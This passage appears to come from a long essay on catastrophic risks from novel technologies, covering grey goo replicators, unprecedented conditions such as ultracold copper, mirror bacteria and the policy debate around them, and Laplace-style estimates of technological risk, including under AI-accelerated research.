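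People fear runaway replicators because repeated doubling is so fast. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or 5.5 × 10¹⁷ grams. A replicator containing a trillionth of a gram of carbon would have to multiply 5.5 × 10²⁹-fold to use it all. Since log₂(5.5 × 10²⁹) ≈ 98.8, that takes 99 doublings, which would last 33 hours at 20 minutes each.

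*E. coli*, which lives in nearly everyone's gut, can double every 20 minutes in a rich broth, and a dry cell weighs about a third of a trillionth of a gram. At that rate, one cell's descendants could consume the biosphere in a day and a half. The calculation shows only that something must stop the growth, and most of the things that stop *E. coli* would also hinder a self-replicating machine.

### What stops a replicator

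Replicators can keep doubling only while new copies can reach fresh food. A population that can grow only at its edge grows much more slowly. The most detailed study of grey goo is *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.) Freitas calculated that replicators drifting on the wind from a single place would need about a month to cover the Earth. Someone who released them in many places could avoid most of this delay.

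Energy is a harder constraint to overcome. Plants on land hold roughly 100 million joules per square metre, about ten times what a clear day's sunshine delivers. Rock is nearly useless as fuel, because its natural radioactivity supplies at most a few trillionths of the power that published designs would need. So the machines would have to consume living things or run on sunlight. If they were made of diamond-like carbon, they would contain more chemical energy than the wood they consumed, and Freitas thought they might run out of fuel before carbon.

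A shortage of one element can also slow growth, as a lack of iron does for plankton in parts of the open ocean. The designs Freitas examined were about 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, while living tissue is about 0.2 per cent. Waiting for enough sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. But a designer could ease this limit by choosing more common elements.

Copying errors are another problem. Freitas estimated that the smallest plausible machine of this kind would contain about 70 million atoms. Suppose each machine made two copies before it wore out, and a single misplaced atom was always fatal. The population would shrink unless the machines misplaced fewer than one atom in 100 million. Practical machines would have to tolerate some faults, as cells do, but then some of the faulty copies might evolve to eat the others.

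Predators and parasites strongly limit population growth in nature. By a common estimate, viruses kill about a fifth of the ocean's microbes every day. Predation and parasitism may be the only limit that a replicating machine made of unfamiliar materials could escape entirely, at least at first.

### Waste heat

Freitas's main result is that the faster machines converted the biosphere into copies of themselves, the more they would heat the planet. He assumed that building a kilogram of machinery would release 100 million joules and that the biosphere weighs 5 trillion tonnes, so converting all of it would release 5 × 10²³ joules. If the Earth's surface were 4 °C warmer, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more into space. Radiating the heat away at that rate would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. Machines fast enough to heat the planet above 100 °C would boil away the water in their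 food.

Two of Freitas's inputs need correcting. The census by Bar-On and colleagues implies about half as much living matter as he assumed, which roughly halves his estimated time. He also assumed that the Earth's surface radiates heat as readily as carbon black, and he calculated that using the Earth's actual average adds about 40 per cent to the time. With both corrections, the estimate is about 14 months.

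The assumption of 100 MJ per kilogram matters much more. *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) gives figures for *E. coli* which imply that the bacterium releases only about 5 MJ per kilogram of new dry cells. The table applies Freitas's formula, with his original biomass, to three levels of waste heat.

| Heat released per kilogram | Time to convert the biosphere with 4 °C of warming | Time if the surface reaches 100 °C |
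|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ (Freitas's assumption) | 20 months | 16 days |
| 5 MJ (*E. coli* in rich broth) | 1 month | 19 hours |
| 0.1 MJ (Drexler's theoretical minimum) | 14 hours | 23 minutes |

*E. coli* in broth gets many of its building blocks ready-made and doesn't have to digest wood. A machine that could digest anything would probably release more heat than *E. coli* does. Freitas also knew of no design that came near 0.1 MJ. Even so, his figure of 20 months applies to one kind of machine, and physics alone might allow a much shorter time.

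England tried to calculate the minimum heat a replicator must release. The laws governing molecules allow every process to run backwards, though usually with a tiny probability. The less likely a process is to reverse, the more entropy it must produce, mostly by releasing heat. A cell that forms quickly and lasts a long time is very unlikely to fall back into its ingredients in the time it took to grow, so making one must release a lot of heat. England calculated that *E. coli* releases less than three times the minimum for its growth rate and durability. That would put its minimum at roughly 1.7 MJ per kilogram, and durable, fast-growing replicators would have to release more heat than fragile ones. But *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) disputes that such a bound limits replicators in general, so England's bound can't safely exclude the bottom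 row of the table.

### Whether anyone would notice in time

Freitas concluded that people could detect every kind of grey goo he examined early enough to respond. They could detect fast replicators by their heat. If these doubled every 100 seconds and released 100 MJ per kilogram, heat would start to limit their growth when they made up only 0.001 per cent of living matter. Even if they warmed the Earth by nearly 20 °C, the last 17 doublings would then take about seven months. Slow replicators would take years, during which people could find them by sampling soil and water. Freitas also estimated that replicators would have to remove somewhere between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass each year to outpace plant regrowth.

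His calculations include a case that leaves much less time to respond. Solar-powered machines floating in the air might block out the sun in two days, and a 1 per cent dimming would give only three and a half hours' warning. Dust monitors might detect them sooner. His proposed defence was a worldwide fleet of other tiny machines, built in advance.

In an email discussion that May, a critic argued that such a defence would need some of the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, and that grey goo could have destroyed the world many times over before anyone built it. Bradbury (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, replied that existing sensors could already detect very small hot spots. That answers the doubt about detection, but nobody has built the fleet. I think Freitas's heat limits are fairly good evidence that people would see most kinds of grey goo coming, but weak evidence that they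 could stop it.

Drexler later argued that self-replicating machines are unnecessary. Early proposals relied on them because a production system that copies itself can expand quickly and cheaply. *Safe exponential manufacturing* (Phoenix and Drexler, 2004) proposed factories in which nanoscale tools stay fixed in place and work on prepared chemicals. One factory could still make the parts for another, so capacity could keep doubling, but the tools could not move, run on natural materials or mutate. Phoenix and Drexler thought a dangerous replicator would be very difficult to build and that there would be little incentive to try, and they wanted governments to ban building one.

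Their argument implies that an industrial accident is unlikely, and Freitas agreed that omnivorous replicators would take a long, deliberate effort to develop. It is less reassuring about someone who wants to build one. The discovery cost would be enormous, and no ordinary business would pay it, but the use cost could be close to zero because the first working replicator would make all the others.

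Chemists also disagree about whether such a machine could work. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist, argued that guiding a reaction atom by atom takes something much like an enzyme. Enzymes are flexible molecules that mostly work in water, so a machine that relied on them would resemble a living cell. Drexler replied that Smalley had attacked a design he never proposed. If Smalley was right, the evolutionary record is much stronger evidence against grey goo, because evolution has explored enzymes in water for billions of years. It has never explored diamond machinery, so if Drexler was right, most of the reassurance must come from the physical limits.

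### When life did overrun its surroundings

Around 2.45 billion years ago, atmospheric oxygen rose from at most about one part per million to perhaps 1 per cent, according to *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*. The oxygen came from cyanobacteria, which had evolved a form of photosynthesis that splits water and releases oxygen as waste. It probably removed methane and other greenhouse gases from the air, and at about the same time ice sheets spread close to the equator.

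Oxygen damages cells that have no protection against it, and most life at the time had evolved without it. Biologists therefore think oxygen killed a great many microbes, although *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* describes the direct evidence of a mass extinction as scant. The same article attributes two of the five largest known mass extinctions, in the late Ordovician and late Devonian periods, to biological evolution.

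Cyanobacteria changed the biosphere through their waste oxygen, without ever coming close to consuming it. A calculation about doublings leaves out this kind of effect. *Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity* puts the gap between their appearance and the rise in oxygen at a few hundred million years, if dates based on microfossils are right. For most of that time, iron and volcanic gases removed the oxygen. Some organisms evolved defences against it, and others, including our ancestors, came to depend on it. So evolution has produced replicators that transformed the whole planet, but cyanobacteria took far longer to do so than any human project would.

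Invasive species spread much faster. In 1859 a landowner in the Australian colony of Victoria released about two dozen rabbits. By 1950 Australia had some 600 million, which is about 25 doublings in 91 years. The rabbits stripped pasture across much of the continent, yet grass and sheep survived. Chestnut blight, a fungus that reached North America from Asia, killed more than three billion American chestnut trees in about 50 years, but other trees filled the gaps and the forests remained.

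Some pathogens have wiped out whole species. Two native rat species on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, disappeared within about ten years after ship's rats arrived around 1900. DNA from museum specimens suggests that a parasite carried by the newcomers wiped out at least one of the two species. By one widely cited count, a fungus that infects amphibian skin has contributed to the decline of about 500 species and the probable extinction of 90.

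In most of these cases, people had brought together organisms that evolved apart. The rabbits had left most of their predators and diseases behind, and the chestnuts had never faced the fungus. A long record of coexistence is therefore better evidence about organisms living among the species they evolved with than about organisms introduced from another continent or a laboratory.

The cases also show that whether a replicator counts as catastrophic depends heavily on the threshold. None of these invaders consumed the biosphere, or even a continent. But a disease that did to humans what the Christmas Island parasite did to rats would kill far more than 15 per cent of the population, which is Bostrom's threshold. It would barely change the biosphere, because humans make up only about 0.01 per cent of the carbon in living things.

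### Descendants and small steps

In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) suggest testing any proposed improvement to the human body by asking why people haven't already evolved that way. Evolution may have selected for something else, it may have been unable to make the change, or conditions may have changed since. We can also ask why a dangerous replicator hasn't already evolved, and any of these answers could apply.

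Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, so damage to other organisms matters only if it helps or hinders reproduction. The myxoma virus is an unusually clear example. Scientists released it in Australia in 1950 to control rabbits, and the original strain killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, strains that killed about 70 to 95 per cent had largely replaced it. Rabbits infected with these milder strains lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to spread the virus. The rabbits also evolved resistance.

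Selection doesn't always make pathogens milder. A virus that spreads before its host falls ill loses little if the host later dies. The amphibian fungus can survive in frogs that tolerate it, so it can go on infecting a rare species until none are left. Still, a person who designed a pathogen to kill as many hosts as possible would be looking for something that evolution doesn't select for.

Each evolutionary step also has to leave a working organism. Bostrom and colleagues use the human appendix as a possible example. Losing it altogether might once have been an advantage, since appendicitis was often fatal before surgery and antibiotics. But a smaller appendix seems more likely to become infected, so people with slightly smaller ones would have done worse, and evolution may have been unable to eliminate it gradually.

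A rough calculation shows how few specific DNA changes bacteria are likely to make at once. A particular letter of their DNA changes to another particular letter about once in ten billion divisions. Four specified changes would therefore occur together about once in 10⁴⁰ divisions, or about once in the whole history sketched above, even if every bacterium had started with the right DNA. Five would take about 10⁵⁰ divisions. Bacteria can get around this limit by accumulating viable changes one at a time or by picking up whole genes from one another, but those genes also had to evolve. An engineer can work backwards from a goal and make hundreds of changes at once, even if the intermediate stages would have been useless.

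Evolution may be unable to produce some materials. Bostrom and colleagues think it unlikely that any organism could make diamond. Bacteria can produce microscopic metal crystals but cannot join them into a solid piece.

Lack of time is a much weaker explanation for the absence of runaway replicators, at least among microbes. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. For humans that is over 200,000 years, but for bacteria that divide every 20 minutes it is about four months. If a single viable mutation could have turned a common bacterium into a slightly better omnivore, the mutant would have had ample time to take over.

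I think the evolutionary record comes close to ruling out one kind of grey goo, a replicator made of ordinary biochemistry that could be reached by small viable steps and could eat nearly everything under the conditions in which life evolved. Natural selection would have favored each step, because it would have given the organism more food and therefore more descendants, and evolution had an enormous number of trials in which those steps could have occurred. The record is much weaker evidence against a pathogen that kills most of one species, because evolution has produced several such pathogens.

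Even ordinary organisms now live under some new conditions. Farmers plant huge areas with genetically similar crops, and aircraft can carry a pathogen between continents within a day. An organism that would once have died out in one valley might now find hosts almost everywhere.

A designer could also make a change so large that the evolutionary record doesn't cover the result. For example, mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary cells, would need nearly all of their machinery reversed at once, because a half-reversed cell would not work.

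## Substances, organisms and conditions that nature never produced

In 2014, physicists at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy probably made the coldest cubic metre in the universe. They cooled a 400-kilogram copper vessel of that volume to 6 millikelvin, or six thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, and kept it there for more than 15 days. They were preparing CUORE, an experiment that looks for an extremely rare kind of radioactive decay.

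In *Cool risks outside the envelope of nature*, Anders Sandberg considers whether anyone could have known that this was safe. The universe was hotter in the past, and radiation left over from the Big Bang still keeps space at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. Even the coldest known natural place, an expanding gas cloud called the Boomerang Nebula, is about 1 degree above absolute zero, more than 150 times as warm as the vessel. Cosmic rays had already produced collisions like the LHC's, but apparently nothing in nature had ever been as cold as the vessel. With no natural trials, n is zero and the 3/n rule gives no limit on the risk.

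There was no theoretical reason for alarm either. Critics of the LHC could cite papers on strangelets and black holes, but for cold copper Sandberg can only invent dangers, such as matter changing into an unknown form like the fictional ice-nine, matter collapsing into a black hole, or the experiment angering "alien spacegods". One could invent such hypotheses endlessly, and there is no evidence for or against them.

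Earlier laboratory work covered part of the gap. Physicists had been cooling smaller pieces of copper to lower temperatures for decades, and since 1995 they have cooled tiny clouds of atoms to about a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero. Only the combination of size and cold was new, so any danger would have had to appear in 400 kilograms of copper but not in a few kilograms.

### Precaution without evidence

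One version of the precautionary principle, which Sandberg calls its "stupid head", would forbid anything outside the range of natural events. Under another version, the "ugly head", people should investigate before they do anything risky, but the only way to investigate a cubic metre of copper at 6 millikelvin is to make one. Theorists could study the risk beforehand, but nothing would constrain their scenarios.

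Sandberg sees a slight reason for concern, because one possible explanation of the Fermi paradox is that experiments of this kind destroy civilisations. Even a tiny probability, multiplied by the lives of everyone on Earth, can give an unacceptable expected loss. But he rejects a ban, because most human activity is new in some way and most new events don't lead to disaster. For example, the world's population has never been this large, and nobody can prove that this is safe.

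A reader who commented on the essay was stricter, and saw enough reason not to run CUORE, though not enough to spend much effort fighting the physicists over it. The reader suggested considering such experiments in bulk. A million of them might carry a combined risk of perhaps 0.1 per cent, and people could postpone them until they could run them somewhere more expendable, such as Mars. The risk per experiment would then be one in a billion, or eight expected deaths if a disaster killed all eight billion people.

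The figure of eight deaths depends entirely on the 0.1 per cent, which is a guess. Ord and colleagues' reply about the dropped pencil also applies: without a plausible mechanism, refusing to act seems as likely to destroy the world as acting. The reply is somewhat weaker here because very cold copper lacks warm copper's safety record of billions of years, but nobody can say how much difference that should make.

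Sandberg knew of nobody else who had worried about the dangers of cooling matter. He suspects that people will have taken no precautions against most big new disasters because they saw no obvious reason to.

### Similar in the wrong respects

The sampled region consists of the conditions, substances and designs that nature or people have tried often enough to reveal a hazard. Its edge is hard to locate because everything is new in some respect. The copper vessel was new in its combination of size and temperature, but also in its exact shape and the date it was cooled. Physicists ignore the last two because, according to their theories, neither matters. A natural-experiment bound therefore always depends on a theory about which differences matter.

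The history of CFCs shows how easily people can get this wrong. In 1930 the American engineer Thomas Midgley inhaled some of the first CFC refrigerant and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither very poisonous nor flammable. Nature makes almost no CFCs. But sea spray puts far more chlorine into the atmosphere each year than the CFC industry ever did, which could have wrongly reassured anyone worried about what chlorine from CFCs might do to the air.

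But the chlorine in sea spray is in salt, and rain washes nearly all of it out before it can reach the ozone layer. CFCs barely dissolve in water and survive long enough to drift up there, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees the chlorine. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this argument in 1974, 44 years after Midgley's demonstration. The natural record of chlorine in the lower atmosphere was nearly irrelevant to its effects 20 kilometres up.

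### Natural reactors and bombs

Nuclear fission could have misled people in the same way. About two billion years ago, uranium deposits at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, sustained chain reactions. Uranium-235, which fissions easily, made up over 3 per cent of natural uranium at the time. It decays faster than the more common uranium-238, so its share has since fallen to 0.72 per cent.

Water seeping through the ore slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split other nuclei. As the reaction heated the rock, the water boiled away and the reaction stopped. It started again once the rock cooled and water returned. The Oklo reactors ran this way for hundreds of thousands of years, at an average power of perhaps 100 kilowatts.

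Fission chain reactions occurred naturally in more than a dozen places at Oklo without an explosion, because boiling water kept them safe. A physicist who had known this and the reason for it in 1940 would still have been wrong to conclude that fission could not explode, as the Trinity test showed five years later.

A bomb needs much purer material than natural ore and a reaction that grows faster than heat can stop it. No known geological process has produced that combination. More natural reactors would not have improved the argument. A million without an explosion would put the risk of the next one exploding at no more than 3 in a million, but that limit would apply only to reactors in wet ore.

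Nobody in 1940 knew that a natural chain reaction had occurred at Oklo. The chemist Paul Kuroda calculated in 1956 that ancient uranium deposits could have sustained one, and French scientists found the evidence in 1972, when they noticed that some uranium from the mine contained 0.717 per cent uranium-235 instead of the usual 0.720 per cent. The reaction had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, but its trace was so faint that they found it only because they were measuring uranium very precisely for another purpose.

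### Molecular handedness

Mirror bacteria are harder to assess than CUORE, which had no plausible mechanism for disaster, or fission bombs, which are no longer hypothetical. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and they have probably never existed in nature, but many biologists can explain in some detail why they might be catastrophic.

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, and what fits one form may not fit the other. Louis Pasteur discovered this property, called chirality, in the nineteenth century. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

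The laws governing chemistry are almost perfectly symmetrical between left and right, so a cell built entirely from mirror-image molecules should work just as well as the original if its food is also mirrored. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to mirror bacteria, reports no convincing evidence that the handedness life uses is better than its mirror image. A mirror bacterium would differ from an ordinary one only in how it interacted with everything else.

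Evolution can't turn an ordinary bacterium into a mirror one by accumulating mutations. A gene specifies the order of the amino acids in a protein but not their handedness, so the cell still builds a mutated protein from left-handed amino acids. A gradual change would also have to pass through half-reversed cells, which couldn't live. A mirror bacterium may never have arisen in the roughly 10⁴⁰ bacterial divisions in the history of life.

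Chemical reactions outside living things usually make both mirror-image forms of a molecule in equal amounts, so mirror life might also have begun separately when the Earth was young and then died out, as *Microbial Primer* suggests. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* reports the current consensus that no mirror life exists on Earth, but adds that nobody knows for sure. Even if our ancestors outcompeted early mirror life, that would be weak evidence about a modern mirror bacterium, because both kinds of life would have been primitive, there were no animals or plants to infect, and chance could have decided the outcome.

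### The warning of December 2024

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues published a warning in *Science*, titled *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*. They wrote that most of them had begun as sceptics. The group included immunologists, ecologists and synthetic biologists, some of whom had long hoped to create mirror bacteria.

Their central concern arises because organisms often recognise one another by molecular shape. An immune system detects an infection partly by fitting its own molecules to those of the microbe, and a mirror microbe's molecules would often have the wrong shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies.

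Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut lining, and a healthy immune system normally clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. Most pathogens need special adaptations to infect a particular species, but mirror bacteria might not, because the immune systems of many animals and plants could fail to clear them.

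Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Many predators might be unable to digest them, and most antibiotics made by rival microbes might not work on them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

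This is a much stronger basis for concern than anyone has offered for cold copper, but it is still a chain of inferences about an organism that doesn't exist. The immune system may retain some defences. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that some ordinary bacteria have capsules containing right-handed amino acids, and that a vaccine based on one such capsule produced antibodies that helped immune cells engulf the bacteria. But that type of response works without some of the immune system's usual machinery, and the paper describes relying on it alone as "likely not ideal".

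Uzoigwe (2025), in *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes*, goes much further, proposing that mirror organisms would face "almost insuperable disadvantages". The paper argues that immune systems would still attack them, their own defences would be ineffective, and ordinary microbes would outcompete them. It also suggests that their energy-producing machinery would run the wrong way and consume the cell's fuel. This is hard to reconcile with chemical symmetry, since machinery with every part mirrored should still work. The claim about competition is more serious, and other researchers have tried to model it.

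### Food and predators

Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium. The bacterium could use nutrients that have no handedness, but it would have to compete for them with organisms that can also eat nearly everything else. Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues (2026) modelled this competition in *Ecological constraints to mirror life* and concluded that mirror organisms were "highly unlikely" to establish themselves widely.

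The simplest model in their supplementary material has natural and mirror cells competing for one scarce nutrient, such as phosphorus. Let α be how efficiently a cell takes up the nutrient and turns it into growth, and let δ be its death rate. The natural population grows until it has reduced the free nutrient to the level Z at which growth exactly balances death:

α(natural) × Z = δ(natural), so Z = δ(natural) / α(natural).

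A few mirror cells then arrive. Their numbers grow at the rate α(mirror) × Z − δ(mirror), which is positive only if

α(mirror) / δ(mirror) > α(natural) / δ(natural).

If mirror cells and natural cells die at the same rate, the kind that feeds less efficiently always loses. But a less efficient feeder can still win if it dies slowly enough. Suppose, for illustration, that viruses and predators cause three quarters of deaths among natural cells and leave mirror cells alone. Mirror cells would then die at a quarter of the natural rate, and they could spread as long as they fed more than a quarter as efficiently as natural cells.

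In July 2026, six biologists and biosecurity researchers objected in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026) that many of the original paper's models assume mirror and natural cells die at equal rates, which leaves out the main reason for concern. They argue that in surface water, fertile soil and the bodies of animals, most bacterial deaths come from causes that depend on handedness. When Pla-Mauri and colleagues include a predator that eats only natural cells, mirror cells can invade. Pla-Mauri and colleagues say this result applies mainly to damaged ecosystems or unusually strong predation, but Agashe and colleagues reply that strong predation is normal.

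The equations support Agashe and colleagues. In the models, the likelihood of invasion depends on a ratio that nobody has measured, because nobody has a mirror bacterium, so the models don't show that invasion is highly unlikely. The missing measurement also limits what Agashe and colleagues can claim, and they say only that invasion appears plausible in many environments. All six helped write the technical report behind the 2024 warning, so their comment isn't an independent check on it.

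The two groups also disagree about what the apparent absence of hidden mirror life in nature shows. Pla-Mauri and colleagues take it as evidence that mirror life couldn't persist alongside ordinary life. Agashe and colleagues think it more likely that evolution had no way to produce any. If they are right, we should expect to find no mirror bacteria whether such bacteria would thrive or starve, so we can't infer from their absence which they would do. The absence would be evidence only if mirror life had arisen separately and had a chance to survive.

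Pla-Mauri and colleagues also argue that diverse ecosystems resist invaders. Diversity may make invasion harder, but invasive species still establish themselves in the tropics, where ecosystems are especially diverse.

### How close mirror bacteria are

Many of the scientists who dismiss the danger of mirror life argue mainly that it is a long way off. One of several experts consulted by Cara (2026) for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* did not take the threat seriously at all, on the grounds that nobody had come close to making mirror life. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, said that a mirror bacterium would need an entire parallel set of working biological machinery, and that researchers were "nowhere near" that. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules,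 describes mirror organisms as "far beyond the reach of present-day science".

These statements are compatible with the warning. Adamala and colleagues themselves thought mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, which Glickstein and four colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND in November 2026, puts it 10 to 30 years away. If nobody can make mirror life for 20 years, it is not a present danger, but the delay doesn't change how dangerous it would be once made.

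The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of about half a billion dollars for the discovery cost of mirror bacteria. That is a small fraction of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. A small group could not afford it, but many governments and some companies could. The use cost could be far lower, because bacteria copy themselves. If the 38 scientists are right about the danger, mirror bacteria would combine a high discovery cost with a low use cost, which is the most worrying combination for an easy catastrophic technology.

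In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board said that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so increase "the range of actors" who might try (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Ireland found no research group known to be working on a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded projects related to mirror life, some as recently as 2019.

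The practical dispute is mostly about how much research to restrict. The 38 scientists oppose creating mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe, and they want controls on some of the work that would make creating them possible. They don't want new restrictions on most mirror-image molecules, which could be useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Zhu and others think it is too early for a broad moratorium on early-stage research, which might have medical benefits.

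Scientists at a 2025 biotechnology conference at Asilomar, California, signed a statement against creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Several American funders have said they will not support attempts to create it. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that governments have to act before the first mirror organism exists. They expect few reliable warning signs, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They think someone might still create one, for example because they reject the warnings or believe they can control the organism. Nobody could build a safety record for a hazard of this kind without running the dangerous experiment.

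### A test for proposed hazards

To judge a new hazard from the natural record, one can first ask whether nature could have produced it, how often it has done so, and whether survivors would see traces of any disaster it caused. The answers can go into an extended version of the 3/n rule.

Suppose nature has run N trials that look similar to the proposed technology. Let q be the share that really match it in every respect that matters, and let v be the chance that a disaster would have left a trace people could find. If each matching trial has a probability p of disaster, the chance of finding no trace after N trials is (1 − pqv)ᴺ. This falls to 5 per cent when

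p ≈ 3 / (N × q × v).

With 1,000 matching trials and a trace that people could not miss, the limit on p is 0.3 per cent. If only one disaster in a hundred would leave a trace, the limit rises to 30 per cent. If N, q or v is zero, there is no limit on p.

| Proposed hazard | Could nature have reached it? | How often? | Would survivors see the trace? | Limit from nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable black holes from the LHC | Yes | Thousands of times in a single white dwarf | Yes, as missing white dwarfs | Strong |
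| An omnivorous replicator made of ordinary biochemistry | Yes, if small viable steps lead to it | Very often, though most of the 10⁴⁰ divisions were repeats | Only if the disaster left observers | Fairly strong |
| A fission bomb | Not by any known process | Never, as far as anyone knows | Probably, as unusual isotopes | None |
| A cubic metre of copper at 6 millikelvin | Almost certainly not | Probably never before 2014 | Unknown, since nobody has proposed a definite mechanism | None |
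| Mirror bacteria | Not from existing life | Perhaps early in the Earth's history | Doubtful after billions of years | None, or very weak |

People can often estimate N by counting, but estimating q requires understanding the hazard. The imaginary physicist of 1940 would have put q at one for natural reactors, but the correct value for bombs was zero. More trials can't correct such a mistake. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the natural trials are irrelevant, and we would estimate the risk at one in a thousand without them, then the total risk is at least one in 100,000, however large N is.

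The table gives no limit for either cold copper or a fission bomb, so the lack of a limit doesn't show that something is dangerous. Where nature provides no evidence, people have to rely on theory and on experiments that stop short of creating the hazard. For mirror bacteria, the symmetry of chemistry allows an unusually direct experiment, which is to grow ordinary bacteria on mirror-image nutrients. These bacteria face much the same conditions as mirror bacteria would on natural nutrients. *Microbial Primer* recommends such experiments because they could show how well mirror bacteria would feed in the wild without anyone making them.

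## The record of human invention as a sample

People have made a great many things that nature never produced, and none has devastated civilisation. If each invention is a draw from Bostrom's urn, this record is a sample that a statistician can use to estimate the chance that a later draw will be a black ball.

The record contains no black balls only if we consider world civilisation as a whole. Bostrom notes that the European inventions that made ocean travel and distant conquest possible could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. But he sees no sign that any civilisation's own inventions have destroyed it.

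The 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the risk per draw. A forecast also needs a prior, and the best-known choice comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats every possible share of black balls, from none to all, as equally likely at the start. After n harmless draws, the chance that the next one is harmless is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it is, the chance for the one after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. In the product for m future draws, nearly everything cancels, which leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one black ball is therefore

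m / (n + m + 1).

### Four ways to count the draws

In *A toy model for technological existential risk*, Robert Harling (2020) applied this formula to the next hundred years. Inventions have no natural unit, so he tried four ways of counting them. For the fourth, he assumed the world economy would grow by 2 per cent a year.

| What counts as one draw | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Future draws per past draw | Chance of a black ball |
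|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 per cent |
| A year since 1750 | 250 | 100 | 0.4 | 28 per cent |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 1.6 | 62 per cent |
| $1 billion of output since 1750 | 3.9 million | 38 million | 9.5 | 90 per cent |

The answers differ because the ratio of future draws to past draws differs. When there are many draws, the 1 in the formula hardly matters, and a ratio of r gives a chance of r/(1 + r). Measuring output in units of $2 billion would halve both the past and future counts, so the answer would stay at 90 per cent. Harling had noticed that the size of the unit made little difference but hadn't worked out why.

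The choice of unit does matter when there are only a few draws. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquakes for a decade. One treats the decade as a single draw and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 33 per cent. The other treats it as ten yearly draws and gets 48 per cent. As the periods get shorter, the answer approaches 50 per cent, the figure Sevilla and Erdil recommend. They also warn against using the rule to forecast a period much longer than the record. Harling's 90 per cent is therefore the least reliable of his four figures, because it extrapolates to almost ten times as many draws as there have been.

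Calendar years are hard to defend as a measure of discovery, since people discovered far more in 2000 than in 2000 BC. Economic output is a poor measure too, because most spending has nothing to do with discovery. Harling didn't want anyone to take the percentages too literally. He concluded, more modestly, that if most technological development is still to come, its harmlessness so far can't justify much confidence that the rest will be harmless too.

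### A century of research in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI is likely to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. In Harling's second count, with 250 draws so far, the risk for the coming year is 1/252, or 0.4 per cent. If people and machines did ten years' research in that year, the risk would be 10/261, or 3.8 per cent. Over a decade at that pace it would reach 28 per cent, the same as for a century at the current pace. Over a century at the faster pace, there would be another 1,000 draws and the risk would be 80 per cent.

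Doing a fixed amount of research faster doesn't by itself change the total risk, because the draws are the same. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes this point about experiments that each carry a fixed risk, and also considers experiments whose risk depends on how many others are under way. In the model, the hazard per year is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ, so doing the same research ten times faster multiplies the total hazard by 10^(ζ − 1). A 28 per cent chance of disaster would then stay the same at ζ = 1, rise to about 65 per cent at ζ = 1.5 and fall to about 10 per cent at ζ = 0.5.

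Simultaneous discoveries could be more dangerous because people can't think faster to keep up with them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times faster. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a course "filled with far more risks". But one precaution can sometimes cover many experiments, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same however many laboratories might cause an outbreak. Nobody has measured ζ, so we don't know which effect is larger.

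### One in 500 million

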